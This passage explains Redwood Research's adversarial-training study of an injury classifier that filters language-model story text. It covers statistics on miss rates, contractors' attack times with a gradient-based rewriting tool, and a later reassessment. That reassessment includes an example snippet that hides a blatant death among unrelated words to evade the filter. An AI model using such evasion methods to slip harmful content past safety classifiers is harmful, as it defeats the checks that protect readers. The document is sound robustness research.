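Two misses in 2,447 is a rate of 0.08%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%. At 0.3%, a test of this size would average about seven misses and produce two or fewer about 2.5% of the time. At 0.01%, it would average a quarter of a miss, and two or more would be about equally unlikely. The test therefore couldn't have shown an improvement even if there was one. Reliably detecting a halving of the miss rate would require nearly 50 misses in the baseline, which would mean labelling more than two million snippets.

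The misses also depend on debatable labels. Four snippets account for all nine misses in the table, and the researchers considered only one of the four a clear injury. In that snippet, a character says she won't die forgotten, then adds "Not like Alex". Only the classifier trained on all three sources caught it. But that classifier missed a snippet the other three had caught, in which someone tells a man called Logan that he hadn't looked so good last time. Logan may have been hurt or drunk. The first two labellers disagreed on 391 of the test snippets, so small changes in how people read the definition could easily outweigh a difference of one miss.

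### Why the system fails less often than the filter

Ziegler and colleagues also estimate that about 0.003% of the sentences the baseline filter accepted contained an injury. This failure rate is not directly comparable to the miss rate of 0.08%, which is the share of injurious sentences that the filter accepts. The failure rate is much lower because most sentences were harmless to begin with.

The baseline accepted roughly 72,700 of the test snippets, two of which were injurious, a failure rate of 0.0028%. If injurious snippets had been ten times as common in the test set, a filter that missed the same share of them would have had a failure rate more than ten times as high.

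One more correction is necessary because the system keeps trying until it has an acceptable sentence. Suppose that the filter accepts 90% of the sentences written for a breakfast scene and 10% of those written for a sword fight. In a test set with one sentence per prompt, the accepted sentences include nine times as many from breakfasts as from sword fights. When the system runs, however, each prompt ends up with one accepted sentence, so the two kinds of scene count equally. Sword fights also give the filter many more chances to let an injury through. Ziegler and colleagues therefore weight each accepted snippet by the inverse of its prompt's acceptance rate:

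$$\hat{F} = \frac{\sum_{\text{accepted}} c(x,y) / p(x)}{\sum_{\text{accepted}} 1 / p(x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the new sentence, and $c(x,y)$ is 1 if the sentence is injurious and 0 otherwise. Thequantity $p(x)$ is the share of that prompt's sentences that the filter accepts. They estimated it by generating 100 sentences for a prompt. In the example, a sword fight gets a weight of 10 and a breakfast gets 1.11, which makes up for the missing sword fights.

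With this correction, the baseline's failure rate was 0.0030%, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.0070%. After training on all three sources, the rate was 0.0022%, with an interval from 0 to 0.0056%. Without any filter, 2.4% of the sentences were injurious, so the baseline had already reduced injuries by a factor of about 800. The baseline was not trained on any of the adversarial examples, so this reduction came from the strict threshold and the ordinary training data.

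### Minutes per successful rewrite

Adversarial training had a clearer effect on attacked text. Contractors made new attacks on each of the four classifiers, starting from injurious test snippets. Every day, the researchers assigned each contractor a classifier at random without saying which one. The contractors now had to get the score below the filter's real threshold instead of 5%, and other people checked that the edited snippets still described an injury.

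| Attack | Baseline | Trained on all three sources |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

Each figure is the average time per successful rewrite. With the tool, the intervals are narrow (12 to 14 minutes and 24 to 29), so the doubling is real. The experiment without the tool was smaller, and the increase there could be a factor of 1.5 to 3.5. False positive rates were nearly equal, so a stricter filter can't explain the difference.

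However, the time per success measures how long an attack takes, not the false negative rate. It leaves unknown how many injuries even a patient contractor would have failed to get past the filter, and 26 minutes of one person's time is a small obstacle if a single success does serious harm.

The researchers also saved the rewrites aimed at each classifier and tested the other three on them. Later classifiers missed fewer of these than earlier ones did, and the classifier trained on all three sources caught most rewrites aimed at the others. Some of that would happen with any new classifier, since even changing the random seed makes many saved examples fail. But a seed effect should also make rewrites aimed at the last classifier fail against the earlier ones, and these fooled the earlier classifiers nearly as often as they fooled their target. Ziegler and colleagues conclude that most of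 the remaining weaknesses existed before retraining, which had introduced few new ones.

The successful rewrites also became milder. One researcher rated ten rewrites per classifier for how blatant the injury was, without knowing which classifier each came from. In the most blatant one against the baseline, a character pointed out that an injured hand was "your only one". In the most blatant one against the classifier trained on all three sources, a woman in the afterlife sees her father smiling at her, which only implies that he has died. If that pattern holds beyond this small sample, the time needed to produce a rewrite with an equally blatant injury more than doubled.

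### A more sober assessment

Soon after publishing these results, the team concluded it had announced them too positively. Ziegler (posting as dmz, 2022) wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the work had fallen well short of its goal. The filter still failed on randomly sampled text, and adversarial training hadn't reduced those failures.

The classifier also still missed blatant injuries. Nate Thomas, one of the researchers, took about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool to produce a snippet in which two characters talk peacefully about a garden, and then "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly". A string of unrelated words about patrol vehicles and spying follows. The classifier gave the snippet a 0.10% probability of being injurious, below even its strict threshold.

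A follow-up check found that the classifier had never really fitted its adversarial training data. With a threshold of 50%, it classified more than 99% of the held-out tool-assisted rewrites as harmless, although labellers had marked 67% of them injurious, so it missed at least 98% of the injurious ones. Yet the paper reports very low miss rates on held-out examples from every source a classifier had trained on, presumably at the strict thresholds. Both results can be true if most of the injurious rewrites scored between 0.2% and 50%. In that case, training raised their scores enough to exceed a very low threshold, but would have barely improved a filter with an ordinary one.

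dmz blames the small model, which couldn't learn much from about 6,000 examples. The training schedule may have contributed, since the classifier went through the data only once.

The post also offers a less favourable explanation for the doubled attack time. The classifier may have learned to recognise signs of a contractor's rewrite and to flag text with those signs more readily, without becoming more robust to other attacks. The published tests can't rule this out, because both used kinds of attack that the last classifier had trained on. The same concern applies to toxicity classifiers that flag edited text whether or not it is toxic.

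Two of the changes that dmz proposes would be useful for any text filter:

- **Reward blatant examples.** The contractors had no reason to keep the injury obvious, so the training data contained few failures like the exploding eyes.
- **Retrain more often.** The researchers updated the classifier only once while collecting rewrites, and many contractors kept using the same few tricks. Frequent retraining would have blocked those tricks and forced them to find others.

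Frequent retraining worked for Howe and colleagues, but learning to resist the tokens they added is probably easier than learning the many ways to describe an injury.

The definition of an injury was also a problem. Ziegler told Filan he wished that the test had counted only clear injuries and that the training data had used a wider definition, to provide a safety margin. Borderline texts would then have made the filter more cautious in training, but missing one in the test would not have counted as a failure.

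### Replies to the reassessment

Some critics thought the outcome was predictable. Dan H, a machine-learning researcher, called it "wholly unsurprising" after almost a decade of failed defences against adversarial examples. He pointed out that the best image classifiers still misclassified more than half of the images in a standard test when the images were altered in barely visible ways. He thought the fairer comparison was with earlier projects in which people searched for texts that fooled a language model.

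Thomas agreed about the comparison but thought Redwood's classifier did well in it. He had fooled a sentiment model from Dynabench, one of those projects, by hand in about 10 minutes, but needed the tool to beat the injury classifier. This is one person's experience with two different tasks. Contractors beat the injury classifier without the tool in 44 minutes on average, though mostly with borderline injuries.

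Quintin Pope, a commenter on the post, tried the exploding-eyes snippet on GPT-3. Asked directly whether the text contained an injury, GPT-3 answered wrongly, but it found the injury when Pope's instructions had it go through the text step by step. Thomas replied that a different model could be expected to handle an example made against the filter, and that how easily someone can find a failure by attacking the new model itself matters more. Pope answered that GPT-3 had failed on the same snippet without the step-by-step instructions, so the way of asking made a difference. Nobody in the discussion attacked the step-by-step version, and Pope noted that the rewriting tool would be hard to adapt to it, because such a classifier has no single score whose gradient the tool could use.

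Another commenter asked why the project had ended when the team had so many ideas for improving it. dmz answered that the main changes would have meant starting almost from scratch, and that the team could learn faster from simpler tasks. The team chose tasks in which a program can recognise a failure, so it no longer has to wait for people to label the results of each new attack.
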